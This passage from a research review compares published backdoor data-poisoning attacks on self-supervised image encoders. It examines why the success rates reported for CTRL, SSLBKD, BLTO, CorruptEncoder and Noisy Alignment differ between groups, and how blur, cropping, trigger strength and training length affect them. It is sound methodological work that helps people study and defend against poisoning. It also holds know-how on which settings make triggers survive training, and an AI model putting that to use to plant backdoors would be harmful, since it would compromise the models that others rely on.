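|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 99.1% | 86.0% | 13.1 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 99.4% | 90.3% | 9.1 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 99.1% | 81.4% | 17.7 | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 98.7% | 83.1% | 15.6 | 92% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v2 | 45.1% | 11.1% | 34.0 | 38% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 77.6% | 30.5% | 47.1 | 68% |
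| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 31.6% | 8.5% | 23.1 | 25% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 51.0% | 17.2% | 33.8 | 41% |

BLTO is much stronger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100 when measured by raw ASR or captured share. It is stronger on ImageNet-100 with every method when measured by added ASR, but only because the clean encoders there had a lower ASR to begin with.

The choice of correction can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Noisy Alignment has an ASR of 75.9% on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2, and Chen and colleagues report 8.0% for their clean MoCo v2 encoder, apparently with an ordinary patch. Subtracting the clean encoder's rate puts Noisy Alignment ahead, with a gain of 67.9 points against BLTO's 13.1. BLTO is ahead if we instead measure the share captured of the pictures that the clean encoder did not already assign to the target class, which is 94% for BLTO and 74% for Noisy Alignment. Chen and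 colleagues' table lists BLTO's corrected figure beside uncorrected figures for the other attacks. This matters little for attacks that use a patch, since the correction would lower their ASR by about eight points on CIFAR-10 and about one on ImageNet-100.

The added ASR is the better guide to the danger of data poisoning itself, but it is best to report the raw rate and the clean-encoder rate side by side so that readers can use either measure.

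For encoders without a backdoor, Sun and colleagues report an ASR of 10.0–10.4% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which conflicts with the 80–90%. They do not state which trigger, if any, they added to the test pictures. The values almost exactly match the target class's share of each test set, which is what a classifier would score on ordinary pictures or on pictures with a harmless trigger. A pattern built to resemble the target class would probably score higher.

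The rows probably don't use BLTO's trigger, though it's also possible that Chen and colleagues' generator imitates the target class more strongly. Testing the released generator on a clean encoder would settle this without any poisoned training.

In Sun and colleagues' plot of ASR against poison rate, for BYOL on CIFAR-10, the ASR axis starts at 60%, so the ASR apparently stayed high even at the lowest rates. That would fit either a trigger that works largely without the poison or a very efficient poison. A table in their appendix gives an ASR of 90.88% for a MoCo encoder without a backdoor, but this almost certainly doesn't confirm Chen and colleagues' finding, because the table's numbers seem to have been swapped with those of a neighbouring table on SimCLR's temperature setting. The next column, headed SSLBKD, holds exactly the accuracy and ASR of BLTO's default SimCLR run. With the two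 tables swapped back, the clean MoCo encoder has an ASR of 10.18%.

### The strength of the trigger at test time

The abstract of Li and colleagues' paper on CTRL gives a success rate of at least 99% with at most 1% of the training data poisoned. None of CTRL's nine results at a 1% poison rate in the paper's main table reaches 99%. On CIFAR-10, CTRL scores 85.3% with SimCLR, 74.9% with SimSiam and 61.9% with BYOL. It scores between 42% and 84% on CIFAR-100, and between 20% and 39% on ImageNet-100.

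The 99% comes from a separate experiment on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. The strength of CTRL's repeating pattern is called its magnitude. Li and colleagues use a magnitude of 50 for the poisoned training images and 100 for the test images. When they kept the training magnitude at 50 and raised the test magnitude from 50 to 250, the ASR rose from 36% to 99%.

An attacker is free to do this. The encoder is already trained by then, so a stronger trigger on the attacker's own pictures can't lower anybody's clean accuracy. But a stronger trigger is easier to see. Li and colleagues recommend a small magnitude for the poison because it is hard to notice, and a magnitude of 250 is five times as large. Visibility may not matter if the pictures go straight to an automatic filter that no person watches, but the experiment did not show an attack that is both invisible and 99% successful.

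The 99% also lacks its own baseline. Li and colleagues' clean encoders score 9.9–12.2% on CIFAR-10, but a single figure per encoder can't cover every magnitude from 50 to 250. Strong distortions often push a classifier's predictions towards one or two classes, and if the target is one of them, the ASR rises even without poisoning. This effect is probably much smaller for CTRL than for BLTO, because CTRL's pattern wasn't built to look like the target class. Plotting the clean encoder's ASR at each magnitude beside the poisoned encoder's would show the size of the effect.

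The low end of the curve is also uncertain. In a second table, also for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 67.3% at a magnitude of 50, compared with 36% on the curve. At a magnitude of 100, the second table reports 86.3%, close to the main table's 85.3%. The two experiments may differ in the run or in some setting, but a 31-point gap at the same nominal strength is a reason not to rely on any single value.

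Making the trigger stronger in the poisoned pictures too has a different effect. Li and colleagues found that the ASR then climbs to 100% and afterwards falls to zero. They explain this with a simplified model, in which the features of a triggered picture are a mixture of the features of the picture $x$ and those of the trigger $r$:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

From this they derive that the average similarity between a triggered picture of another class and an ordinary picture of the target class is at least

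$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the encoder falls short of giving two copies of a picture identical features. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$, reaches its maximum of about 0.55 near $\alpha = 0.78$, and drops below zero at $\alpha = 0.95$. Intuitively, a faint trigger leaves too little trace in the features, while an overpowering one drowns out the target-class object that it was meant to become associated with. A lower bound that falls doesn't prove that the similarity itself falls, so the experiment carries more weight than the formula.

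To test the explanation, Li and colleagues measured the features directly, without a classifier. For each triggered picture, they found the 100 nearest clean pictures in feature space and recorded what share belonged to the target class. As the trigger grew stronger, this share also rose to 100% and fell back to zero, but it began to fall earlier than the ASR did. The two measures can differ because a classifier divides the whole feature space into regions, and a picture can lie in the target's region without being near any picture of the target class. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues trained a network on labeled data with the same trigger, and the ASR was 100% even though the triggered pictures formed their own cluster, well apart from the target class.

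## Why does the same attack score differently when another group reruns it?

Five groups have published attack success rates (ASRs) for the same few attacks on ImageNet-100, and their results often differ severalfold. Chen and colleagues did the widest set of reruns, testing four older attacks alongside Noisy Alignment. The table compares their ASRs with those of the other groups. A dash means the group gives no number for that method.

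| Attack | Run by | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLBKD | Saha and colleagues (original) | 9.3% | 29.1% | – | – |
| SSLBKD | Li and colleagues | – | 7.6% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| SSLBKD | Sun and colleagues | – | 13.9% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| SSLBKD | Zhang and colleagues | 5.5% | – | – | – |
| SSLBKD | Chen and colleagues | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CTRL | Li and colleagues (original) | – | 37.9% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
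| CTRL | Sun and colleagues | – | 43.2% | 35.6% | 46.6% |
| CTRL | Zhang and colleagues | 28.8% | – | – | – |
| CTRL | Chen and colleagues | 1.1% | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | Zhang and colleagues (original) | 96.2% | – | – | – |
| CorruptEncoder+ | Chen and colleagues | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| BLTO | Sun and colleagues (original) | – | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| BLTO | Chen and colleagues | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |

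Three of the attacks scored much lower when Chen and colleagues ran them than when their inventors did. CTRL fell from 20–39% to under 5%, which is about what a clean encoder scores. CorruptEncoder fell from 96% to 55% with MoCo v2, even though they ran CorruptEncoder+, an improved version that uses a few extra images of the target class. BLTO fell from nearly 100% to 32–78%.

SSLBKD, by contrast, scored higher when Chen and colleagues reran it, at 34% to 70%. Four groups, including its inventors, had measured 5% to 29% with these methods. So Chen and colleagues' setup can't simply be harder on attackers in general.

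### What the groups did differently

The groups' ImageNet-100 experiments differ in nearly every setting that an experimenter can choose.

| Setting | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 64×64 | probably 224×224 | probably 224×224 | probably 224×224 |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 |
| Methods compared | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | MoCo v2 | SimCLR, BYOL, SimSiam | all four |
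| Poison rate | 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Blur during training | no | yes | no | yes |
| Epochs | 500 | 200 | – | 300 |
| Patch size for SSLBKD | 5×5 (given as an example) | 40×40 | – | 50×50 |
| Classifier | two-layer network, 50 labels per class | linear, 10% of labels | nearest neighbours, all labels | linear, 10% of labels |

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a picture the label most common among the labeled pictures whose features are most similar to its own, and it has no weights to train.

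Any two columns differ in several settings, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which setting caused a gap. In a few experiments, researchers changed one setting at a time in another group's attack, testing CTRL with and without blur, SSLBKD with its trigger in a fixed position, and SSLBKD at several poison rates. Chen and colleagues also applied noise and JPEG compression to CTRL's poisoned images. Nobody has run the same attack at 64×64 and at 224×224 pixels with everything else equal.

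When Li and colleagues tested their own attack, CTRL, on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, its ASR rose by 61 points as they raised the poison rate from 0.1% to 1%. Chen and colleagues poisoned half as many ImageNet-100 images as Li's or Sun's group did, which could explain some of the fall in CTRL's and BLTO's scores but makes the rise in SSLBKD's score harder to explain.

The number of labels probably didn't hurt CTRL in the rerun. Li and colleagues found that its ASR rose, and varied less, as they gave the classifier more labeled pictures. Their probe had 50 per class and Chen and colleagues' had about 130, so this difference alone should have raised CTRL's ASR.

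### Blur and the collapse of CTRL

CTRL's trigger is a fine ripple in a picture's colours. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes fine ripples first. Chen and colleagues' recipe blurs each copy of a picture with 50% probability, so in three pairs out of four at least one copy is blurred, though sometimes very lightly. An encoder trained to give the same features to a copy with the ripple and a copy without it will presumably learn to ignore the ripple.

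Chen and colleagues (on CIFAR-10) and Sun and colleagues (on ImageNet-100) tested the effect of blur by training with and without it and keeping the rest of the recipe the same.

| Dataset | Method | CTRL with blur | CTRL without blur | Original result (no blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 11.2% | 40.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 13.4% | 67.9% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 13.4% | 68.5% | 74.9% |
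| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 22.0% | 81.1% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 1.0% | 35.6% | 39.2% |

Both reruns came within about six points of Li and colleagues' figures without blur, but CTRL's effect nearly disappeared with blur. Blur is the best-supported explanation for any such gap in the literature, because two groups found the same effect on different datasets. The close match on CIFAR-10 may be partly luck, since Chen and colleagues apparently poisoned 5% of the pictures and Li and colleagues 1%.

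One result doesn't fit. Zhang and colleagues measured CTRL at 28.8% on ImageNet-100 with MoCo v2 and its standard augmentations, which include blur. They set the ripple's strength to 200, at least twice Li and colleagues' defaults. A ripple that strong is easier to see but may survive blurring. Nobody has varied strength and blur together to check.

SimCLR's developers left blur out of their CIFAR-10 recipe because the pictures are so small, so Li and colleagues' choice to do the same is normal for that dataset. The usual SimCLR and MoCo v2 recipes for full-size ImageNet pictures do include blur. The low rerun figure is therefore the better guide to how well CTRL at its default strength would work against a standard ImageNet recipe, and the high figure is the better guide for CIFAR-10.

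Blur does not explain the other gaps. Adding it raised BLTO's score only from 98.6% to 99.1% in Sun and colleagues' test, so the fall to 31.6% with SimSiam in Chen and colleagues' rerun must have another cause. SSLBKD's patch should also resist blur on large pictures, because it is a 4×4 grid of random colours enlarged to 50×50 pixels, which makes each block about 12 pixels wide.

### Why cropping matters so much

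Random cropping affects these attacks more than any other augmentation does. In the standard recipe, each copy is a random crop covering 20% to 100% of the picture's area, enlarged to full size.

Noisy Alignment and CorruptEncoder depend directly on the cropping step. Both put the target-class content on one side of the poisoned picture and the trigger on the other, and the attack makes progress when one cropped copy shows only the content side and the other shows only the trigger side. A crop that fits inside one half of the picture covers at most 50% of its area. If crop areas are spread evenly between 20% and 100%, 37.5% of crops are that small. Both crops are that small in about 14% of pairs, and only some of those pairs land on opposite halves.

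Chen and colleagues tested the idea by raising the minimum crop from 20% to 80% of the picture. Two crops of that size share at least 60% of the picture, so they can't show separate halves. Noisy Alignment's ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, because much of what the encoder learns comes from matching different parts of the same object.

The reason is still uncertain. An encoder with 43% accuracy may have been too poor to learn the backdoor or anything else. Zhang and colleagues ran several tests on CorruptEncoder that help separate the two explanations. They pretrained on one set of 100 ImageNet classes and classified images from another.

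| Change to the augmentations | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 89.9% |
| Random cropping only, no other augmentation | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Everything except random cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Localized cropping, 20% margin | 56.3% | 0.9% |
| Localized cropping, 30% margin | 58.5% | 17.1% |
| Localized cropping, 50% margin | 61.0% | 84.1% |

With cropping as the only augmentation, the encoder was about as inaccurate as Chen and colleagues' encoder with large crops, yet the attack succeeded 69% of the time. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't stop this kind of attack.

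Zhang and colleagues proposed localized cropping as a defence. The program takes the first crop as usual, enlarges its frame by a fixed margin, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged frame. The two crops then show nearly the same part of the picture, so they tend to contain both the object and the trigger or neither. With a 20% margin, the attack failed and accuracy fell by only about five points. With a 50% margin, the second crop could land farther from the first, and the attack was nearly as effective as it was without the defence.

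SSLBKD depends on cropping in a different way, because its trigger patch has to remain in the crop. When Li and colleagues fixed the patch in the lower-right corner of every poisoned image instead of placing it at random, SSLBKD's ASR on CIFAR-10 dropped from 33–53% to about 11%, which is chance level as they count ASR.

The same attack can score differently because a trigger's position affects how many crops contain it. A 20-pixel square crop of a 32-pixel picture can sit in 13 × 13 = 169 positions. Only one of them contains all of a patch in the corner, while all 169 contain a 5-pixel patch in the middle. A group that places its triggers a little closer to the edge, or uses a smaller patch, could therefore report a much weaker attack without changing anything it would think to list.

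Cropping explains little of the disagreement in the reruns, because Li et al., Sun et al. and Chen et al. all use the same minimum crop of 20%. Cropping does matter to anyone who wants to apply the results to a different training recipe.

### Does the dataset decide the result?

Chen and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers, with correct labels, on SSLBKD's poisoned images. The ASR was 80.9% on CIFAR-10 and 24.8% on ImageNet-100. The same kind of patch is thus much weaker on ImageNet-100 even without self-supervised training, so a low ASR there does not by itself show that self-supervised learning resists poisoning. Their self-supervised encoders were easier to attack than the supervised classifier on ImageNet-100 (ASR 34–70%) and harder to attack on CIFAR-10 (40–69%).

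The comparison does not isolate the effect of the dataset, because the poisoned pictures made up about 5% of CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of ImageNet-100, though they were half of the target class in both. The patch also covered 6% of the picture on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet-100.

Li et al. and Sun et al. come closer to a fair comparison between datasets, because both groups poisoned 1% of the images throughout and left out blur. Each cell in the table gives the ASR with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, in that order.

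| Attack | Run by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Li and colleagues | 85.3 / 61.9 / 74.9% | 68.8 / 42.3 / 83.9% | 20.4 / 37.9 / 39.2% |
| CTRL | Sun and colleagues | 32.2 / 23.9 / 34.8% | 53.5 / 85.7 / 65.0% | 46.6 / 43.2 / 35.6% |
| SSLBKD | Li and colleagues | 33.2 / 46.2 / 53.1% | 4.2 / 6.3 / 4.9% | 10.2 / 7.6 / 5.5% |
| SSLBKD | Sun and colleagues | 20.8 / 17.0 / 12.9% | 33.6 / 41.6 / 10.2% | 6.2 / 13.9 / 13.1% |
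| BLTO | Sun and colleagues | 91.3 / 94.8 / 84.6% | 90.4 / 92.1 / 86.2% | 96.5 / 99.8 / 98.6% |

Li and colleagues' results suggest that attacks get weaker as images become larger and more varied. Sun and colleagues' results don't show this pattern, since CTRL was weakest on CIFAR-10 and BLTO was strongest on ImageNet-100. For SSLBKD on CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, one group measured 4% and the other 34%. The dataset clearly matters, but the two groups disagree about which datasets are easy to poison, and the answer seems to depend on the attack.

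Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from a difference in the encoders' clean accuracy. Their encoders reach about 90%, close to what SimCLR's developers reported, while Li and colleagues' reach about 80%. Sun and colleagues argue that a victim would prefer the more accurate recipe, so their lower ASR for CTRL is the realistic one.

Better encoders do not fully explain the difference in CTRL's ASR. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the classifiers, since Sun and colleagues used the labels of the whole training set and Li and colleagues used 50 per class. If better encoders resisted CTRL, its ASR should also have been lower in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet-100 experiments, where clean accuracy was about 30 points higher, but with SimCLR it was more than twice what Li and colleagues reported. The temperature $\tau$ in the SimCLR loss may have played a part, because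 Li and colleagues set it to 0.5, while Sun and colleagues used 0.2 in a CIFAR-10 experiment that tracked CTRL's ASR over 800 epochs. The target class may also have differed. Sun and colleagues targeted trucks, while Li and colleagues targeted aeroplanes (class 0) in at least one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Gaps that nobody has explained

The most puzzling pair of results is for SSLBKD with MoCo v2. Zhang and colleagues measured 5.5% and Chen and colleagues 50.9%, though both used ResNet-18, 650 poisoned images, blur, and a linear probe on 10% of the labels. The known differences are that Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with batches of 256 and a 40-pixel patch, while Chen and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with batches of 512 and a 50-pixel patch, and rescaled the features before the probe. They may also have attacked different classes. Zhang and colleagues targeted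 the Greater Swiss Mountain dog.

The choice of class probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the original ten MoCo v2 runs by Saha and colleagues, the ASR ranged from 2% to 30%, well below 50.9%. Patch size is a plausible cause, since both groups found that a larger patch helps their own attacks, but neither tested patch size on SSLBKD. Starting from one group's recipe and changing these settings one at a time would require training only a handful of encoders, probably in fewer than 200 GPU-hours.

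CorruptEncoder's fall from 96% to 55% could have the same causes, plus one specific to this attack, the choice of reference pictures. The attack builds its poisons from just three pictures of target-class objects, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may fail if those pictures mostly show features that several classes share. Chen and colleagues used the official reference pictures, which should have ruled out this cause. Longer training may have contributed, because the ASR in Chen and colleagues' runs often declined after an early peak, but even that peak was only 60–80%. Zhang and colleagues also state a learning rate of 0.6, ten times the value in the SSLBKD recipe that they say they adopted. This is probably a misprint, but a group that copied it would get a different encoder.

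BLTO depends on how well the attacker trains the network that generates its triggers. Sun and colleagues trained this generator against a simulated victim in their CIFAR-10 tests. When they replaced SimSiam with BYOL in training the simulated victim, the ASR against a real SimCLR encoder dropped from 91% to 72%. When they did not train the simulated victim on the poisoned data, the ASR against SimSiam dropped from 85% to 17%. A rerun with a poorly trained generator could therefore score far below the original even with the same victim. This may explain Chen and colleagues' result on ImageNet-100, although the lower poison rate and the different encoder are equally possible explanations. On CIFAR-10, their BLTO rerun scored higher than the original, at about 99% with every method, perhaps because they poisoned more images.

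The largest gap arises because two groups tested different attacks under the same name. Li and colleagues report that PoisonedEncoder scores about 1% on ImageNet-100, and Zhang and colleagues report 76.7%. PoisonedEncoder has no trigger of its own, so Zhang and colleagues gave it the same patch and reference pictures as their own attack. Li and colleagues left it aimed at particular pictures and found that it didn't carry over to triggered pictures in general.

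### When the referee is also a competitor

All of these reruns come from groups that were introducing a new attack, and in each group's main comparison the new attack came first or very nearly first. This can happen without cheating, because a group tunes its own attack over dozens of runs but takes a rival's settings from a repository. It also naturally develops its attack on the training recipe that it later uses for the comparison. Li and colleagues trained without blur, a condition under which CTRL works, while Chen and colleagues trained with blur.

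The ranking can also depend on how a group calculates the attack success rate (ASR). Chen and colleagues report that Noisy Alignment improves on earlier attacks by 1.2 to 45.9 points on ImageNet-100. The 1.2-point improvement is with BYOL, where Noisy Alignment scored 71.4% and SSLBKD scored 70.2%. BLTO scored 77.6% with BYOL, and it falls behind only after Chen and colleagues subtract its score on a clean encoder. They have a good reason for the subtraction, but a reader who looks only at raw ASRs would rank BLTO above Noisy Alignment with BYOL.

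Some baselines in the same table may have been below their best. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment beat BadEncoder, which Chen and colleagues treated as an upper limit, with three of the four methods, for example by 79.9% to 65.1% with SimSiam. An attacker who controls the training can do everything that a data poisoner can, so a true upper limit would score at least as high as Noisy Alignment. More tuning would probably have raised BadEncoder's score.

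Several groups took steps to be fair. Zhang and colleagues gave SSLBKD and CTRL hundreds of pictures of the target class, while their own attack used three. They also averaged each result over three runs. Chen and colleagues added CIFAR-10 results without blur, which made CTRL look far better than it otherwise would have.

A rival's rerun is good evidence when the result goes against the rival's interest. Chen and colleagues had no reason to make SSLBKD look strong, so their 34–70% deserves more weight than a similar figure from its inventors would. Their low figure for BLTO on ImageNet-100 is weaker evidence, because an imperfect reimplementation could have caused it. CTRL's collapse under blur is more convincing than the other low figures, because the test was simple and the attack worked again once the blur was removed.

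### The case for a common benchmark

The same problem appeared earlier in research on poisoning supervised classifiers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed that groups had tested attacks with identical goals under inconsistent conditions, and that success rates were highly sensitive to those conditions. Some attacks became much less effective once the victim used ordinary data augmentation. In response, the paper introduced a standard set of tests. Wu, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) then built *BackdoorBench*, a shared codebase and public leaderboard, and used it to run eight backdoor attacks against nine defences, for about 8,000 combinations in all.

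Both benchmarks were built around supervised learning. Self-supervised poisoning does not appear to have an established equivalent, and the most recent comparisons come from groups with a method of their own. Results have differed even when groups shared code. Sun and colleagues used the official implementations of SSLBKD and CTRL and took their SimCLR training code from CTRL's repository, but their CIFAR-10 result for CTRL was still 53 points lower than Li and colleagues'.

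A benchmark with a single fixed recipe would make scores more consistent but hide the differences that the reruns revealed. CTRL would look harmless if the recipe included blur and like one of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10 if it didn't. A useful benchmark would have to report each attack with and without blur, on several target classes, and next to a clean encoder tested with the same trigger. Testing six attacks with four training methods, ten target classes and two blur settings would require 480 encoders. One MoCo v2 run on ImageNet-100 took Saha and colleagues 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, the benchmark would take more than 11,000 GPU-hours, nearly five times what their main experiments needed. Using three classes per attack would reduce the total to about 3,500.

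## Does longer training strengthen or weaken the backdoor?

Published results are mixed. In some runs the attack success rate (ASR) peaks in the first third of training and then falls, while in others the backdoor is still strong after 800 epochs. The evidence is limited because most papers measure ASR only once, on the finished encoder, and groups that train for different lengths also differ in many other ways.

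The clearest record of a decline is in an appendix to the Noisy Alignment paper, where Chen and colleagues plot the ASR of CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100 at successive checkpoints (copies of the encoder's weights saved during training). With both MoCo v2 and BYOL, ASR reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and often fell afterward. The 300-epoch runs in their main comparison ended at 55.1% with MoCo v2 and 20.4% with BYOL. If those runs followed the plotted curves, ASR fell from its peak by 40 to 60 percentage points with BYOL and by 5 to 25 with MoCo v2.

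The plot covers only three trials and two of the four training methods, so it can't show how common the decline is. It also tracks only ASR. Adding a clean-encoder curve would help little, since a clean encoder's ASR of about 1% can't explain a fall from 60%. Clean accuracy at the same checkpoints would be more useful, because nobody would deploy an encoder from epoch 50 if it still classified ordinary pictures badly.

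Chen and colleagues see a comparable trend in CTRL on CIFAR-10 across several target classes, but in those runs they had degraded the poisoned images with noise or JPEG compression. Both treatments directly damage CTRL's trigger, a faint ripple, so the curves mix the effect of a weakened trigger with the effect of long training.

The curves also don't show what a shorter run would have produced. Chen and colleagues lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, along a cosine curve:

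$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the starting learning rate, $t$ the current epoch and $T$ the planned length of the run. At epoch 100 of 300 the rate is still 75% of its starting value, whereas in a run planned for 100 epochs it would have reached zero. An encoder taken from the middle of a long run therefore differs from one that finished a short run.

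Liu and colleagues tested shorter training as a possible defence against PoisonedEncoder. When they trained SimCLR for fewer than their default 300 epochs, both the ASR and the accuracy of the classifier built on the encoder fell. Their explanation is that the attack needs enough training to give the attacker's chosen image and the pictures of the target class similar features. This result agrees with the early rise in Chen and colleagues' curves, but it is weak evidence about a later decline. Each figure rests on only ten pass-or-fail trials, so a true rate of 80% has a standard error of about 13 points, enough to hide a loss like MoCo v2's. PoisonedEncoder's task is also easier, because its target picture appears in the poisoned images themselves, while a trigger has to work on thousands of pictures the encoder has never seen.

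### Alignment, uniformity and a conjecture

Chen and colleagues conjecture that uniformity, the pressure to spread different images apart, loosens the tie between trigger and target class in later epochs. The SimCLR loss contains this pressure explicitly. Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the loss into two terms:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

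The left-hand term rewards similarity between the two copies of one image, which is alignment. The right-hand term penalises similarity between copy $i$ and everything else in the batch, which is uniformity. (The sum also includes the partner $j$, but the pull on $j$ outweighs that push.)

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave each property a measure of its own. With features $f(x)$ scaled to length one, and with their usual constants,

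$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, e^{-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are two copies of one image and $x$ and $y$ are independent images. Lower is better for both. An encoder that gave every image identical features would score a perfect 0 on alignment and the worst possible 0 on uniformity. An even spread over a sphere with many dimensions brings uniformity close to −4.

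The loss pushes copies $i$ and $k$ apart with a strength proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)$, so the push is strongest between copies whose representations are already similar. With $\tau = 0.5$, a pair with similarity 0.9 gets a push about 5 times as strong as a pair with similarity 0.1. With $\tau = 0.2$, it is about 55 times as strong.

Poisoned images have similar features because they share a trigger, and a successful backdoor also makes their features similar to those of ordinary pictures of the target class. The loss therefore pushes poisoned images away from each other and from those pictures harder than it pushes apart most other pairs. To separate them, the encoder has to rely on something other than the trigger, such as the background or the object. If it does, the features of a triggered panda picture will depend more on the panda and less on the trigger, which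 would produce the decline that Chen and colleagues saw.

Chen and colleagues offer the idea as a conjecture and say that it echoes what Sun and colleagues observed, but the two accounts match only in part. Sun and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs and tracked how close the triggered images lay to the target class. They report that neither SSLBKD nor CTRL achieved a high similarity at any stage, whereas Chen and colleagues describe a similarity that rose and then fell. Besides uniformity, Sun and colleagues also blame augmentation, which they say damages the triggers.

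Their measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the average features of the triggered images and those of the target class, divided by the average similarity among all classes. Uniformity lowers the denominator as training goes on, so the ratio can rise even when the triggered images and the target class move apart. For example, if the similarity to the target fell from 0.6 to 0.4 while the average among classes fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio would rise from 1.2 to 2.0.

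Two of Chen and colleagues' own results seem to conflict with the conjecture. BYOL does not explicitly push images apart, yet CorruptEncoder ended far lower with BYOL than with MoCo v2. SimSiam, which also lacks this push, ended at 26.1%, while SimCLR, which has it, ended at 42.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that the mechanisms that stop BYOL and SimSiam from giving every image the same features also spread images out. If they are right, the formula above no longer explains why poisoned images in particular should be affected.

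The other awkward result comes from an attack that requires control over training. Chen and colleagues used the ordinary contrastive loss but trained on pairs in which one copy came from a triggered picture and the other from a picture of the target class. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was between 96% and 99% at the end of training with all four methods. Uniformity was also acting in these runs, so it doesn't remove a backdoor by itself. A poisoned dataset yields such pairs only when random crops fall in the right places, and the backdoor's survival may depend on whether this happens often enough to outweigh the pressure to spread representations apart.

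A simpler possible explanation is that, as the encoder gets better at recognising objects, the object in a triggered test picture starts to affect its output more than the trigger does, whatever the cause of the improvement. Recording $L_{\text{uniform}}$, clean accuracy and ASR at every checkpoint would help distinguish the two explanations, especially if the experimenter repeated the run with a different $\tau$.

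### Backdoors that survive 800 epochs

Some long runs end with a strong backdoor. The defence paper *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* includes results for SimCLR encoders trained on data poisoned by CTRL. After 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour classifier gave an ASR of 93.8% before any defence, with a clean accuracy of 84.7%. After 1,000 epochs on ImageNet-100, the ASR was 42.5% and the clean accuracy 43.7%. Li and colleagues' 500-epoch runs had given ASRs of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 20.4% on ImageNet-100.

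This doesn't show that longer training strengthens the backdoor, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The CIFAR-10 runs in the defence paper used a ripple of strength 100, twice the strength Li and colleagues used in training. The classifiers also differed, and the poison rate is uncertain, because the results table gives 5% and the description of the attack gives 0.5%. On ImageNet-100, the 5% figure can't be right if the poisoned pictures all came from the target class, as they do in CTRL, because it would require about 6,500 pictures from a class that has about 1,300.

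In the ImageNet-100 run, the experimenters also raised the ripple's strength from 100 for the first 700 epochs to 200 for the last 300. An attacker who has planted pictures in somebody's dataset can't strengthen them during training. The 42.5% therefore doesn't measure how well a fixed poison lasts, and without a curve of ASR over training, readers can't tell what the ASR was at epoch 700.

The CIFAR-10 result shows that a CTRL backdoor can be strong after 800 epochs. But Sun and colleagues also ran CTRL against SimCLR on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs, and their main table gives an ASR of 32.2%, about 60 points lower. The number of epochs therefore can't be what decides the outcome. The temperature $\tau$, the strength of the ripple and the number of poisoned images are better candidates.

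### Best checkpoint or final checkpoint

When ASR rises and then falls, the choice of checkpoint can reverse a paper's conclusion. CorruptEncoder with BYOL looks strong at its best checkpoint, where ASR is 60–80%, but mediocre at its last, where ASR is 20.4%. Chen and colleagues state that they measure at convergence unless they say otherwise, which lowers their figures for any attack that peaks early. At convergence, SSLBKD beats CorruptEncoder with BYOL by 50 points, but the order might have been different at epoch 100.

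Reporting the best checkpoint also biases the result upward, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually above the true level. Suppose a group saves a checkpoint every ten epochs of a 300-epoch run and the ASR varies around a constant level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the 30 readings were independent, the best would be about 10 points above the true level on average. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real bias would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever attack fluctuates most. A fair comparison would also have to use the clean encoder's best checkpoint for the baseline.

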